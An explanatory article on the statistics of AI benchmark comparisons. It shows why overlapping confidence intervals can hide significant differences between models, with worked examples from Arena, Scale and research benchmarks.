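# Overlapping Confidence Intervals as a Test of Whether Two AI Models' Benchmark Scores Differ

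## Benchmark scores and their error bars

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks that developers and outside testers use to score AI models. The score is usually the percentage of questions a model answers correctly. A different but equally good set of questions would have given a somewhat different score, so some publishers of results draw an error bar around each score to show how far off it could plausibly be through chance. Readers who follow the overlap rule call two models tied if their error bars overlap, and treat the higher score as a real lead if they don't.

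Many benchmark results come with no statistics. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 benchmarks from research on language models and machine learning, found that researchers rarely ran statistical tests. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) says that only 16% of benchmark papers report any statistics.

If model A correctly answers 740 of the 1,000 questions in a benchmark and model B correctly answers 700, their scores are 74.0% and 70.0%. A may be the better model, or the choice of questions may have happened to favor it.

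### Why a score is an estimate

Model A got 740 of these 1,000 questions right, so its score on them is exactly 74.0% and needs no error bar. Uncertainty arises when someone uses the score to claim more, for instance that A is better than B at mathematics or programming, because such a claim also covers questions that neither model was asked.

Statisticians treat a benchmark as a sample of questions. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, a guide from the AI company Anthropic, assumes that the questions were drawn at random from an infinite, unseen "super-population". Under that assumption, each model has a true accuracy, the share of the whole population it would answer correctly, and its benchmark score is an estimate of that accuracy. The assumption is convenient but sometimes hard to justify, since benchmark developers seldom choose their questions at random.

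*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives an example in which one model gets 50 of 100 true-or-false questions right and another gets 52. Even if both models always give the same answer to the same question, so that running the benchmark again would reproduce the scores exactly, the two-question lead is weak evidence that the second model is better, because the scores also depend on which questions were chosen. A model with a true accuracy of 50% will get more than 50 right on some random sets of 100 questions and fewer on others, with a standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance from the average) of 5 questions.

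Sometimes only the questions in the benchmark matter. Wang mentions a driving-theory test whose questions are public, and famous open problems, where the goal is to solve that particular problem. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) call performance on the fixed set of questions "benchmark accuracy" and performance on all potential questions of the same kind "generalized accuracy".

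Error bars for generalized accuracy are longer than those for benchmark accuracy because they allow for the selection of the questions. NIST's own summary, *New Report* (2026), points out that two models may therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. The ordinary error bar, whose formula is below, is valid for generalized accuracy but too long for benchmark accuracy. Most people who compare models want to know about the wider population of questions, so the ordinary bar is usually the right one.

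### The standard error and the 95% interval

The standard error (SE) is the typical distance between an estimated score and the value it estimates, due to chance. For right-or-wrong questions it follows from a short calculation. Write a model's true accuracy as a fraction p, and mark each answer 1 if right and 0 if wrong. The mark on a randomly drawn question is then 1 with probability p and 0 with probability 1 − p, and its average is p. The variance of the mark, meaning its average squared distance from p, is p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p², which simplifies to p(1 − p). Averaging n independent marks divides the variance by n, and taking the square root brings the result back to the scale of the score:

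SE = √( p(1 − p) / n )

The true p is unknown, so the analyst uses the observed score instead. For model A, this gives a standard error of √(0.74 × 0.26 / 1,000) = 0.0139, or 1.39 percentage points.

Analysts use the central limit theorem (CLT) to turn the standard error into an interval. The theorem states that the average of many independent marks scatters around the true value in the bell shape of a normal distribution. About 95% of a normal distribution lies within 1.96 standard deviations of its centre, so the 95% confidence interval is the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, accept this method for benchmarks with thousands of questions but reject it for small ones.

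| Model | Correct out of 1,000 | Score | Standard error | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 740 | 74.0% | 1.39 points | 71.3% to 76.7% |
| B | 700 | 70.0% | 1.45 points | 67.2% to 72.8% |

The two intervals overlap between 71.3% and 72.8%. A reader who follows the overlap rule would call A and B tied.

The length of the bar depends mostly on n, and halving the standard error takes four times as many questions. HumanEval, a programming benchmark, has only 164 questions, and Wang calculates a standard error of about 4 points there for a model that scores 50%. The length also depends on the score, because p(1 − p) is largest at 50% and falls towards zero as the score approaches 0% or 100%. This is why B's bar is slightly longer than A's. A model that scored 95% on the same 1,000 questions would have a standard error of only 0.69 points.

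Published error bars do not all show 95% intervals, however. Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects benchmark results, uses plus or minus one standard error in its main plots. In a separate post, *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors* (2026), Arawjo complains that AI companies commonly do the same, often without labelling the bars. These bars are about half as long as a 95% interval and have only about a 68% chance of capturing the true value. A's would run from 72.6% to 75.4% and B's from 68.6% to 71.4%, so they would not overlap. The same 2,000 answers would therefore look like a tie in a chart with 95% intervals and a clear lead in a chart with standard errors, so readers need to know which kind of bar a chart uses.

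### What the 95% means

The 95% means only that if a tester repeatedly drew a fresh set of 1,000 questions from the question population, scored model A on each set and computed a new interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain model A's fixed true accuracy. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) add in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* that the 95% holds only if every assumption behind the calculation is correct, including the assumptions about how the data came about.

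The 95% describes how often the method produces an interval that contains the true value, not the probability that A's true accuracy lies between 71.3% and 76.7%. *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals* attributes the mistake of reading it as that probability to confusing what the analyst knows before seeing the data with what the analyst knows afterwards. Before the test, the interval has a 95% chance of containing the true value, but once it has been calculated, it either contains that value or doesn't.

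To give the probability that the true accuracy lies in one particular interval, an analyst needs a prior distribution, which states how plausible each possible accuracy was before the test. The analyst can then compute a Bayesian credible interval, which contains the true accuracy with a stated probability. With 1,000 questions, the distinction hardly matters in practice. If the prior treats every accuracy from 0 to 100% as equally likely, the credible interval for A runs from about 71.2% to 76.6%, almost the same as the confidence interval. In his post, Arawjo calls the difference largely irrelevant to practical decisions, which seems fair for large benchmarks.

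A score on new questions has less than a 95% chance of falling inside today's 95% interval, because both the old score and the new one have sampling error. Greenland and colleagues put the chance at 83% when the two studies are equally precise. Many people expect 95%, which is a more damaging misreading than the previous one. If a tester scored A on another 1,000 questions, a result outside the range of 71.3% to 76.7% would not be very surprising.

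Training does little to prevent these mistakes. Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026), in *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, reviewed 55 studies of how students, researchers and professionals interpret these statistics. In one study, 562 Dutch students and researchers judged whether six statements about a 95% confidence interval were true. All six were false, but about 2% of participants rejected them all, and the more experienced participants did no better than the rest.

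### Null hypothesis, p-value and power

To decide whether a gap between two scores is more than luck, statisticians start from a null hypothesis, usually that there is no difference. Here, the null hypothesis is that A and B have the same true accuracy on the question population. Statisticians then calculate the p-value, which is the probability of a gap at least as large as the observed one if the null hypothesis and all the other assumptions of the test are correct. For A and B, it is the probability that two equally accurate models would score at least 4 points apart, in either direction.

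The p-value calculation assumes that the models are equal, so the p-value cannot be the probability that they are. Greenland and colleagues stress that a p-value may be small because the models differ or because something else in the set-up was wrong, and the p-value does not show which.

The significance level is a cut-off the analyst fixes in advance, nearly always at 5%. If the p-value is at or below it, the analyst calls the difference statistically significant. Lytsy and colleagues trace much of the confusion in this area to the merger of two older ideas. Ronald Fisher used the p-value to measure the strength of evidence in a particular case. Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson wanted a rule that would limit errors over many repetitions, and the 5% cut-off belongs to their approach.

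A false positive is a finding that two models differ when they are equally good. A test at the 5% level produces a false positive in about 5% of comparisons between equally good models. The chance that a significant result is false is a different quantity. If a tester compared only equally good models, about 5% of the comparisons would give a significant result, and all of those results would be false.

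A test can also make the opposite error and miss a real difference. Its power is the chance that it detects a difference of a given size when that difference exists. If A is truly 4 points better than B, a test with 80% power for a 4-point difference would find a significant difference in 80% of repetitions and miss it in the other 20%. Adding questions increases power. For this reason, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance for outside evaluators from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of governments, mentions power analysis as a check on whether a benchmark is large enough.

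Miller works through such a check. The aim is to detect a 3-point difference with 80% power at the 5% level, and the number of questions required is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × V / 0.03²

where 1.96 comes from the significance level, 0.84 from the power, and V is the variance of the gap between the two models' marks on a single question. Miller sets V at 1/9 and arrives at 969 questions, hence the advice that new benchmarks should have at least 1,000. That V assumes that the tester knows each model's probability of answering each question correctly. If each model instead gives one answer per question, which the tester marks right or wrong, Miller's own assumptions about difficulty raise V to 4/9 and the requirement to roughly 3,900 questions. A thousand questions is then on the low side for a 3-point difference.

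When a test has low power, a non-significant result is weak evidence that two models are equal, because the test would often give the same result if they differed. Greenland and colleagues list several common misinterpretations, including the belief that a non-significant result shows the null hypothesis to be true. A leaderboard reader who calls two models tied because their error bars overlap comes close to making this mistake.

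### One model's interval and the interval for a difference

Each interval in the table above concerns one model. A's interval, 71.3% to 76.7%, would be the same if B had never been tested. Whether A is better than B depends on the difference between their true accuracies, which is estimated at 4.0 points. This estimate has its own standard error and 95% interval, and a difference of zero means that the models are equally accurate.

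Bowyer and colleagues explain that a two-sided test at the 5% level rejects the null hypothesis exactly when the 95% interval for the difference excludes zero. The interval also gives a range of plausible sizes for the lead, which a verdict of "significant" does not.

Miller illustrates the format with two invented models, Galleon and Dreadnought. Each comparison needs only one interval, and the reader checks whether it contains zero. On MATH, a mathematics benchmark, Galleon leads by 2.5 points, and the interval for the difference runs from +1.2 to +3.8. The lead is significant because the interval excludes zero. On HumanEval, Galleon trails by 3.1 points, a larger gap, but the interval runs from −7.2 to +1.0, so the result is compatible with no difference.

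Charts of benchmark results seldom include an error bar for the difference between two models. They show one error bar per model, and readers compare the bars by eye. Arawjo writes that this way of finding the best model "does not answer the question". For A and B, the chart would show two error bars that overlap from 71.3% to 72.8%, and none for the 4-point gap.

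## How the overlap rule is used to compare and rank AI models

Most readers apply the overlap rule by eye, but Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena, then LMArena), one of the best-known AI leaderboards, uses it to assign ranks. Visitors type in any request they like, two models answer it, and the visitor votes for the better answer before the site names the models. The site had collected about 240,000 votes on more than 50 models by January 2024, when *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) described its methods.

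### From votes to ranks

Arena turns votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to rank players from the results of their games. Each model m has a score ξₘ, and the probability that it beats model k depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(m beats k) = 1 / (1 + e^(ξₖ − ξₘ))

Two models with equal scores each win half the time. Arena's software finds the scores that best fit the votes and puts a confidence interval around each one. According to LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023), a post by the group that started the site, Arena first used chess-style Elo ratings, which varied a good deal. The group therefore shuffled the votes into 1,000 different orders and computed ratings for each. It took its first confidence intervals from these shuffles, but they were too wide.

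Until November 2025, Arena used the intervals to rank each model M by a formula:

rank of M = 1 + the number of models whose lower bound is above M's upper bound

Cherry Studio's *Model Leaderboard* (2025), an automated copy of Arena's table for 25 June 2025, lists a model from xAI with a score of 1422 and an upper bound of 1426. Only two models, both from Google, had lower bounds above 1426, so the xAI model ranked third. Two OpenAI models scored higher, at 1428 each, but their lower bounds were 1425 and 1424, so they did not lower its rank. All three shared third place with a model from DeepSeek.

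Chiang and colleagues give a guarantee for this kind of rank. If every model's true score lies inside its interval, any model whose lower bound is above M's upper bound must be better than M. The formula then counts only models that are truly better, although it may miss some of them. So if the probability that all the intervals contain their true scores is at least 95%, the probability that no model on the board is ranked worse than it should be is also at least 95%, though some models may be ranked better than they should be.

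The guarantee holds only if all the intervals contain their models' true scores at once. On a board of 50 models with ordinary 95% intervals, two or three would typically miss, so the guarantee requires wider intervals. Chiang and colleagues plot both kinds and acknowledge that the ranking technically requires the wider ones. In their simulations, the ordinary intervals contained the true score about as often as they should, but this is a weaker property than all of them being correct at once. The public code behind the leaderboard, LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, computes 95% intervals. If it computes them one model at a time, the guarantee does not cover the published ranks.

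Another weakness of the older rank was that greater uncertainty improved it, because it was the best rank a model could plausibly hold. A model with few votes has a wide interval and therefore a high upper bound, so few rivals have intervals entirely above that bound.

LMArena published a new method on 14 November 2025. Each model now has a raw rank, which is its place in the order of scores, with no ties. Next to it is a rank spread, which runs from the best rank the intervals allow to the worst. The best rank is the old formula. The worst rank is:

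worst rank of M = 1 + the number of other models whose upper bound is above M's lower bound

Arena describes the two ends of M's rank spread as an optimistic and a pessimistic case. In the optimistic case, M's true score is at the top of its interval and every other model's is at the bottom of its own. The pessimistic case is the reverse. If every interval contains its model's true score, every model's true rank lies within its spread.

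The table for 29 March 2026, copied in Cherry Studio's *モデルランキング* (2026), illustrates the improvement. Google's gemini-3-pro scored 1486 ± 4 from 41,631 votes, and OpenAI's gpt-5.4-high scored 1484 ± 8 from 5,570. The old formula would have ranked both third. Their rank spreads, 3 to 8 and 3 to 10, show that the second model's position is less certain. Neither method corrects for companies that test several private variants of a model on Arena and publish only the best.

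### Ties that do not form groups

Under the overlap rule, unlike in sport, a model can tie with two others that do not tie with each other. Suppose that a third model, C, answers the same 1,000 questions as A and B and gets 660 right, with a standard error of 1.50 points. The table gives the ranks that Arena's formulas would produce for the three models.

| Model | Score | 95% confidence interval | Older Arena rank | Rank spread |
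|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 74.0% | 71.3% to 76.7% | 1 | 1 to 2 |
| B | 70.0% | 67.2% to 72.8% | 1 | 1 to 3 |
| C | 66.0% | 63.1% to 68.9% | 2 | 2 to 3 |

A's interval overlaps B's, and B's overlaps C's, but A's lower bound of 71.3% is above C's upper bound of 68.9%. Under the rule, A ties with B and B ties with C, but A beats C, so the three models can't be sorted into groups of equals. The older rank puts A and B joint first and C behind them, although B is no more clearly separated from C than from A.

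The rank spread causes a different problem. Arena calls two models tied if their rank spreads overlap, which can produce ties where the overlap rule finds a difference. The spreads of A and C both include rank 2, so Arena calls them tied even though their intervals are well apart. But A can be second only if B is first, and C can be second only if B is third, and A is ahead of C in every case the intervals allow.

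In the March 2026 Arena table, two models had overlapping rank spreads even though their score intervals did not overlap. Anthropic's claude-opus-4-6-thinking scored 1504 ± 6, so its lower bound was 1498, and gemini-3-pro scored 1486 ± 4, so its upper bound was 1490. Their rank spreads were 1 to 4 and 3 to 8. A third model, gemini-3.1-pro-preview, scored between them at 1493 ± 6, and its interval overlapped both of theirs. To compare two particular models on Arena, it is better to use their scores and intervals than their rank spreads.

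A series of ties under the overlap rule can hide a lot of progress. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one scale, and Epoch AI publishes a 90% confidence interval for nearly every model on it. Epoch AI also lists the successive record holders among reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, from OpenAI's o1-mini in September 2024 to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. GPT-5 has no interval because Epoch AI fixes its score at 150 to set the scale. Excluding GPT-5, every record holder after o1, released in December 2024, has an interval that overlaps its predecessor's. A reader who applied the rule at each new record would have counted ten ties in a row. Over the same period, the record rose by almost 20 points, from 142.7 to 162.5, and the first and last intervals in the series (140.9 to 143.7 and 159.3 to 165.8) are far apart. With 95%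 intervals, which are wider, successive record holders would have overlapped even more.

### Scale's leaderboards

Scale AI, which supplies training data and runs its own benchmarks, once used ranks that resembled Arena's. In May 2024, SiliconANGLE (2024) reported that three models shared first place on Scale's coding leaderboard because their scores were very close and Scale claimed only 95% confidence in them. Scale's older leaderboards had a column headed "95% Confidence".

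Scale has since stopped giving joint places. On 22 October 2026, the overview from Scale Labs, its research arm, numbered the top three models on each leaderboard 1, 2 and 3, whether or not their ranges overlapped. Of the 19 leaderboards, 17 gave a ± value with each score, and on 15 of those the ranges of the first two models overlapped. On a test of visual reasoning, for example, Google's Gemini 4 Argon was first with 55.4 ± 4.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was second with 53.6 ± 4.1. On DrugDiscoveryBench, two entries with the same score, 65.4, were ranked second and third.

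The overview did not explain what the ± values meant, so a reader cannot tell whether they are ordinary 95% intervals. This matters a lot for DrugDiscoveryBench, which has 82 tasks and a leading score of 68.7 ± 2.5. If each task is scored as pass or fail, the standard error is 5.1 points and a 95% interval would be about ± 10. Either the tasks earn partial credit, which can shorten the interval, or the ± 2.5 leaves out the uncertainty from the choice of tasks.

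The Remote Labor Index, which tests whether AI agents can do paid freelance work, had no ± values. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 led with 21.25%, ahead of GPT-6 Astra with 20.83% and Fable 5.1 with 17.92%. These percentages match 51, 50 and 43 successes out of 240 projects. If there were 240 projects, Opus 5.5 completed only one more than GPT-6 Astra.

Scale also runs a leaderboard based on users' votes. Scale Labs' *SEAL Showdown Methodology* states that each score will have a confidence interval, as scores on Arena do, but mentions no rule for ties.

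### The rule on question benchmarks

Researchers who study benchmarks with fixed questions have also used the rule, and some have stated it explicitly. In *Analysis of Systems' Performance in Natural Language Processing Competitions*, Nava-Muñoz, Graff and Escalante (2024) tell competition organisers that two systems differ significantly if their intervals do not overlap, and that the two averages could be the same if the intervals partly overlap. They present this as a method for independent samples, although the systems in each competition classified the same texts.

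The overlap rule can miss a difference, as Nava-Muñoz and colleagues' own data show. In one competition, systems classified 694 Spanish tweets as for vaccination, against it, or neutral. The best entry's score had a 95% interval of 0.773 to 0.844 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the score of the second-placed team's best entry had an interval of 0.699 to 0.781. These intervals overlap, so the entries tie under the rule. Nava-Muñoz and colleagues then compared the two entries tweet by tweet and calculated an interval for the difference between their scores. It ran from 0.021 to 0.115, which excludes zero, so they concluded that the entries did differ.

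Some newer work still uses the simpler rule. In *MÖVE*, Dalerci, Michael and colleagues (2026) present a benchmark for the German public sector and test 39 models on it. They calculated 95% intervals with a bootstrap, which repeatedly draws a new set of questions at random from the existing ones, with repeats allowed, and recomputes the score to see how much it varies. They then counted how many of the 38 pairs of neighbouring models in each ranking had intervals that did not overlap, and how many models had intervals that overlapped the leader's.

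| Task | Median length of interval (scores run from 0 to 1) | Neighbouring pairs with separate intervals | Models in the top tier, including the leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarisation | 0.015 | 7 of 38 | 1 |
| Question answering | 0.028 | 2 of 38 | 16 |
| Topic extraction | 0.037 | 1 of 38 | 7 |
| All three combined | 0.016 | 6 of 38 | 10 |

Dalerci and colleagues advise readers to treat the rankings for question answering and topic extraction as broad tiers, which is sensible when so few neighbouring models have separate intervals. But they also call every model in the top tier "statistically indistinguishable" from the leader, which goes too far because two models can differ significantly even when their intervals overlap. The edge of a tier is also somewhat arbitrary, as with A, B and C, because the interval of the last model inside will often overlap with that of the first one outside.

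The size of a tier also depends on how the benchmark's developers combine its datasets. MÖVE gives each dataset equal weight, so small datasets, whose scores are less precise, add a lot of uncertainty to the total. When Dalerci and colleagues weighted the datasets by size, the top tier shrank from 16 models to 4 for question answering and from 7 to 1 for topic extraction. They kept equal weights, which is a reasonable choice, to preserve the influence of the datasets they had built specially for public administration.

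Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *On Predicting the Post-training Potential of Pre-trained LLMs*, use the rule to show that models differ. They measure how often a model, before its final training, assigns a higher probability to the better of two answers, in order to predict which models will do well afterward. They report bootstrap intervals for 16 models and write that the lack of overlap between the intervals of the leading models and those of the middling ones confirms that the gaps are statistically significant.

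This inference is sound if the intervals are valid, because two models whose 95% intervals don't overlap have scores that differ significantly at the 5% level. The rule can mislead when applied to models in the same table whose intervals do overlap. On 1,559 pairs of answers to complex instructions, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B scored 75.6%, with an interval of 73.4% to 77.6%, and Google's Gemma3-12B scored 71.3%, with an interval of 69.0% to 73.5%. The intervals overlap by 0.1 points, so the models tie under the rule. Yet an unpaired z-test, which divides the 4.3-point gap by a standard error computed as if the two scores were independent, gives a p-value below 0.01.

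### One standard error mistaken for a 95% interval

All these uses depend on the reader knowing what kind of interval is shown. *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors* opens with a chart in which OpenAI's GPT-5.5 seems to be the clear winner, because its error bar does not overlap any other model's. These bars show one standard error. When Arawjo redraws them as 95% intervals, they overlap, and GPT-5.5 no longer seems to be the clear winner.

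Arawjo is right that the short bars in the original chart encourage overconfidence about which model is best. But the longer bars in the corrected chart can obscure a real difference, and they do not show that GPT-5.5 is tied with its rivals. He concedes in a footnote that two 95% intervals can overlap slightly even when the difference is significant.

The labels on published results are often too vague for readers to make the correction themselves. Arawjo found that Google DeepMind gave plus or minus one standard error for a system that solves mathematics problems. Anthropic labelled the bars on some recent results "Error bars computed by bootstrap sampling within problems", which leaves it unclear whether they are standard errors or confidence intervals, or at what level. The words "within problems" suggest that the bars reflect repeated attempts at the same problems rather than the choice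 of problems. The only report he found with 95% intervals was from METR, which measures how long a task AI agents can complete. METR labelled the intervals clearly but drew them so faintly that they were hard to see.

Experienced scientists confuse the two kinds of bar as well. For a 2005 paper, *Researchers Misunderstand Confidence Intervals and Standard Error Bars*, Belia and colleagues surveyed researchers who had published in psychology, behavioural neuroscience and medicine journals. Participants moved two averages with error bars on a website until they judged the difference to be only just significant at the 5% level. The 473 responses suggested that many had serious misconceptions about how error bars relate to significance and did not properly distinguish standard errors from confidence intervals. Many also did not recognise that it matters whether the two averages come from separate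 groups or from repeated measurements of the same people, an issue that arises when two AI models answer the same questions.

Mistaking standard-error bars for 95% intervals, or the reverse, can greatly change how strong the evidence appears. Two charts could look identical, each showing two independent scores with equal standard errors and bars that just touch. If the bars are 95% intervals, the p-value is about 0.006, which is strong evidence of a difference. If they show one standard error, the p-value is about 0.16, which is weak evidence.

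Even clearly labelled error bars encourage people to think in terms of yes or no. Arawjo cites experiments by Correll and Gleicher (2014), who found that readers of bar charts tend to treat a value as either inside the margin of error or outside it. People drew more accurate conclusions from gradient plots, in which the 95% interval is a solid block of colour that gradually fades beyond its ends. Arawjo proposes a version for AI benchmarks that also marks the 99% and 99.9% intervals, each fainter than the last. It is harder to say exactly where two bars stop overlapping on such a plot.

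## Why overlapping intervals can hide a significant difference

The overlap rule and the standard test for a difference both use the standard errors of the two scores, but the overlap rule adds them, which overstates the uncertainty about the gap between the scores. Models with overlapping intervals, such as Qwen3-8B and Gemma3-12B, can therefore differ significantly.

The standard test assumes that the two scores are independent, meaning that the chance error in one gives no information about the chance error in the other. This would be true if each model had answered its own random set of questions. A and B answered the same 1,000 questions, so their scores are probably correlated, which usually makes the overlap rule even stricter. A chart of scores and error bars doesn't show this correlation, so readers who have only the chart have to start with the calculation for independent scores.

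### Two ways to combine the standard errors

The unpaired z-test divides the gap between two scores by the standard error of that gap. When two estimates are independent, the variance of their difference is the sum of their variances, so the standard error of the gap is √(SE_A² + SE_B²). The result of the division, z, is the size of the gap in standard errors. If the models were equally accurate, z would lie beyond 1.96 in either direction in about 5% of repetitions. The difference is therefore significant at the 5% level if

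gap > 1.96 × √(SE_A² + SE_B²)

Under the overlap rule, the lower end of the higher interval must be above the upper end of the lower one. If A has the higher score, this means that A's score minus 1.96 × SE_A must be greater than B's score plus 1.96 × SE_B. Rearranged, the condition is

gap > 1.96 × (SE_A + SE_B)

The overlap rule's threshold is never the smaller of the two, as squaring the sum shows:

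(SE_A + SE_B)² = SE_A² + SE_B² + 2 × SE_A × SE_B

The last term cannot be negative, so the sum of the standard errors is at least √(SE_A² + SE_B²), and it is larger unless either standard error is zero. For the same reason, the two shorter sides of a right triangle add up to more than the longest side.

Any gap large enough to separate the intervals is therefore also significant under the z-test. But a gap between the two thresholds, such as the 4-point gap between A and B, is significant even though the intervals overlap.

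| Criterion | Combined standard error | Gap required | Result for A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpaired z-test | √(1.39² + 1.45²) = 2.01 points | 3.9 points | Significant (z = 1.99, p = 0.046) |
| Overlap rule | 1.39 + 1.45 = 2.84 points | 5.6 points | Tie |

The overlap rule is so strict because the intervals separate only if A would still lead even if its score were 1.96 standard errors too high and B's were 1.96 standard errors too low. When the errors in the two scores are independent, they are seldom both that large in opposite directions.

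The best-known analysis of this problem, *On judging the significance of differences by examining the overlap* (Schenker and Gentleman, 2001), shows that the overlap rule produces fewer false positives than the standard test but misses more real differences. This result assumes that the two estimates are independent, approach the true values as the samples grow, and have a nearly normal distribution in large samples.

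*A Primer on Visualizations for Comparing Populations* (Wright, Klein and Wieczorek, 2019) repeats Schenker and Gentleman's observation that checking for overlap amounts to checking whether an unnecessarily long interval for the difference contains zero. For A and B, this long interval is 4.0 ± 5.6 points, or −1.6 to +9.6. The correct 95% interval for independent scores is 4.0 ± 3.9 points, or +0.1 to +7.9, which excludes zero.

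### How strict the rule is

If both standard errors equal SE, two 95% intervals just touch when the gap is 2 × 1.96 × SE. The standard error of the gap is √2 × SE, so

z = (2 × 1.96 × SE) / (√2 × SE) = 1.96 × √2 = 2.77

This gives the p-value of about 0.006 mentioned earlier for bars that just touch. A reader who requires a gap between two 95% intervals is therefore using a significance level of about 0.6%, not the 5% suggested by the chart's label. When two models are equally good, this rule would produce a false positive in about 1 in 180 comparisons, compared with 1 in 20 for the z-test.

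The figure also holds for percentages, which matters because many benchmark scores are percentages. Cumming (2009), in *Inference by eye*, calculated p-values for many pairs of proportions, with samples of 2 to 100,000, using intervals that can be longer on one side. When the intervals just touched, the p-value was between 0.005 and 0.008 in the great majority of cases, provided that the longer of the two touching sides was no more than about twice the length of the shorter.

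Simulation results match the algebra. Payton, Greenstone and Schenker (2003), in *Overlapping confidence intervals or standard error intervals*, derived formulas for the rule and tested them on simulated data. According to Maghsoodloo and Huang (2010), in *Comparing the overlapping of two independent confidence intervals*, the test used 10,000 pairs of samples from the same normal distribution, so any difference the rule detected was a false positive. They report that the formula's false-positive rate approaches 0.006 as samples get larger. An earlier simulation that Payton published with others in 2000 found rates from 0.0039 with 5 observations per sample to 0.0055 with 50.

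The rule becomes less strict as the standard errors become more unequal. If K is the ratio of the larger to the smaller, intervals that just touch have

z = 1.96 × (1 + K) / √(1 + K²)

The table gives the false positive rates that Maghsoodloo and Huang calculated from this formula. The second column shows how many times as many questions one model would have to answer as another with a similar score to produce each ratio.

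| Ratio of standard errors | Ratio of question counts | z when intervals touch | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2.77 | 0.56% |
| 2 | 4 | 2.63 | 0.85% |
| 5 | 25 | 2.31 | 2.1% |
| 10 | 100 | 2.15 | 3.2% |

As one standard error grows relative to the other, the smaller one has less effect on both thresholds, and the false positive rate slowly approaches 5%. Even if one model answered 100 times as many questions as the other, the rate would still be well below 5%.

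Two models with similar scores on the same number of questions have almost equal standard errors. For A and B, the ratio of the standard errors is 1.04. The overlap rule is strictest when the standard errors are equal, so it is close to its strictest for models with similar scores, which are the ones readers most often need to tell apart.

Intervals for ratings based on votes can differ more in width. In Arena's March 2026 table, the interval was ± 4 points for gemini-3-pro and ± 8 points for gpt-5.4-high. If their scores were independent, a gap of 9 points would be significant, but the intervals would overlap unless the gap was more than 12 points.

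### Overlap and significance in real data

Wright and colleagues use figures from the 2011 American Community Survey to show that two intervals can overlap even when the difference is significant. The average commute took 24.51 minutes in Colorado, with a standard error of 0.19, and 24.11 minutes in Michigan, with a standard error of 0.10. The 90% intervals, 24.20 to 24.82 for Colorado and 23.95 to 24.27 for Michigan, overlapped. But the 90% interval for the difference ran from 0.05 to 0.75 minutes, which excludes zero.

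Because these are 90% intervals, the matching test has a 10% significance level. The difference between Colorado and Michigan has a p-value of about 0.06, so it is significant at the 10% level but not at the 5% level. The example still disproves the general claim, which is supposed to hold at any level whenever the intervals and test match.

*On The Misuse Of Confidence Intervals For Two Means* (Ryan and Leadbetter, 2002) gives a more striking example from a survey of Texas schoolchildren. Pupils in grades 4 to 6 were more likely than those in grades 7 and 8 to agree that students must wear bicycle helmets. The younger group's 95% interval began at 59.0% and the older group's ended at 59.3%, so they overlapped by only 0.3 percentage points. The groups' agreement rates differed by 25.3 points, and the z-test gave a p-value of 0.0099. A reader who relied on the overlap would have dismissed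 a difference that was significant even at the 1% level.

Ryan and Leadbetter also calculated that, with observed proportions of 65% and 40%, the intervals overlap despite a significant difference at every sample size from 30 to 57 per group. The same calculation for scores of 74% and 70% gives a range of 967 to 1,931 questions. For the same observed gap to count as significant, the overlap rule requires about twice as many questions as the z-test.

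Such conflicts are common in published research. Armstrong and Poirier (2025), in *Decoupling Visualization and Testing when Presenting Confidence Intervals*, reanalysed a political science experiment in which people chose which of two students should receive a scholarship. The published chart allowed 30 comparisons of interest between groups of respondents. A reader who judged them by whether the 95% intervals overlapped would have got seven wrong.

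In *The Significance of Differences Interval*, Radean examined all the articles that two leading political science journals published in 2016. In 55% of the studies, the estimates' intervals overlapped and the authors provided no test or other information to settle whether the estimates differed. Radean also cites a search by Schenker and Gentleman that found more than 60 articles in 22 health science journals that used or recommended the overlap rule. The search was not exhaustive, so it does not show how common the practice was.

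### Lost power

The overlap rule has a low false positive rate because it requires a larger gap between scores, but this also makes it miss more real differences. Suppose that A's true accuracy is 4 points higher than B's and that the scores are independent. In repeated tests with 1,000 questions, the observed gap would vary around 4 points with a standard error of about 2 points. The z-test's threshold is 3.9 points, which the observed gap would exceed 51% of the time (the test's power). The overlap rule's threshold is 5.6 points, which the observed gap would exceed only 22% of the time.

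The next table repeats the calculation for other true gaps, with the standard error of the gap held at 2.01 points. The row for a gap of zero shows false positives.

| True gap | z-test finds a difference | Overlap rule finds a difference |
|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 5% | 0.6% |
| 2 points | 17% | 4% |
| 4 points | 51% | 22% |
| 6 points | 85% | 59% |
| 8 points | 98% | 89% |

Checking for overlap loses the most power relative to the z-test when the gap is about 4 to 6 points, which the z-test has a good chance of detecting. Gaps of 2 points are hard to detect with either method on 1,000 questions, and both usually detect gaps of 8 points.

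The overlap rule needs many more questions to match the z-test's power. To have 80% power to detect a true gap of 4 points, the z-test requires about 2,000 questions and the overlap rule about 3,300. The overlap rule also has less power in small samples. In an example from Maghsoodloo and Huang with nine observations in each of two groups, the standard test for small samples had 36% power to detect a difference of 0.8 standard deviations, and the overlap rule had about 10%.

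### Why overlap does not show that two models are equal

A non-significant result from a low-power test is weak evidence that two models are equal (see Colegrave and Ruxton, 2003), and an overlap is even weaker evidence because the overlap rule has less power than the z-test. The intervals for models A and B would overlap in 99.4% of repetitions if the models were equally accurate, and in 78% if A were truly 4 points better. An overlap is therefore only about 1.3 times as likely when the models are equal as when A leads by 4 points, which makes it very weak evidence of equality.

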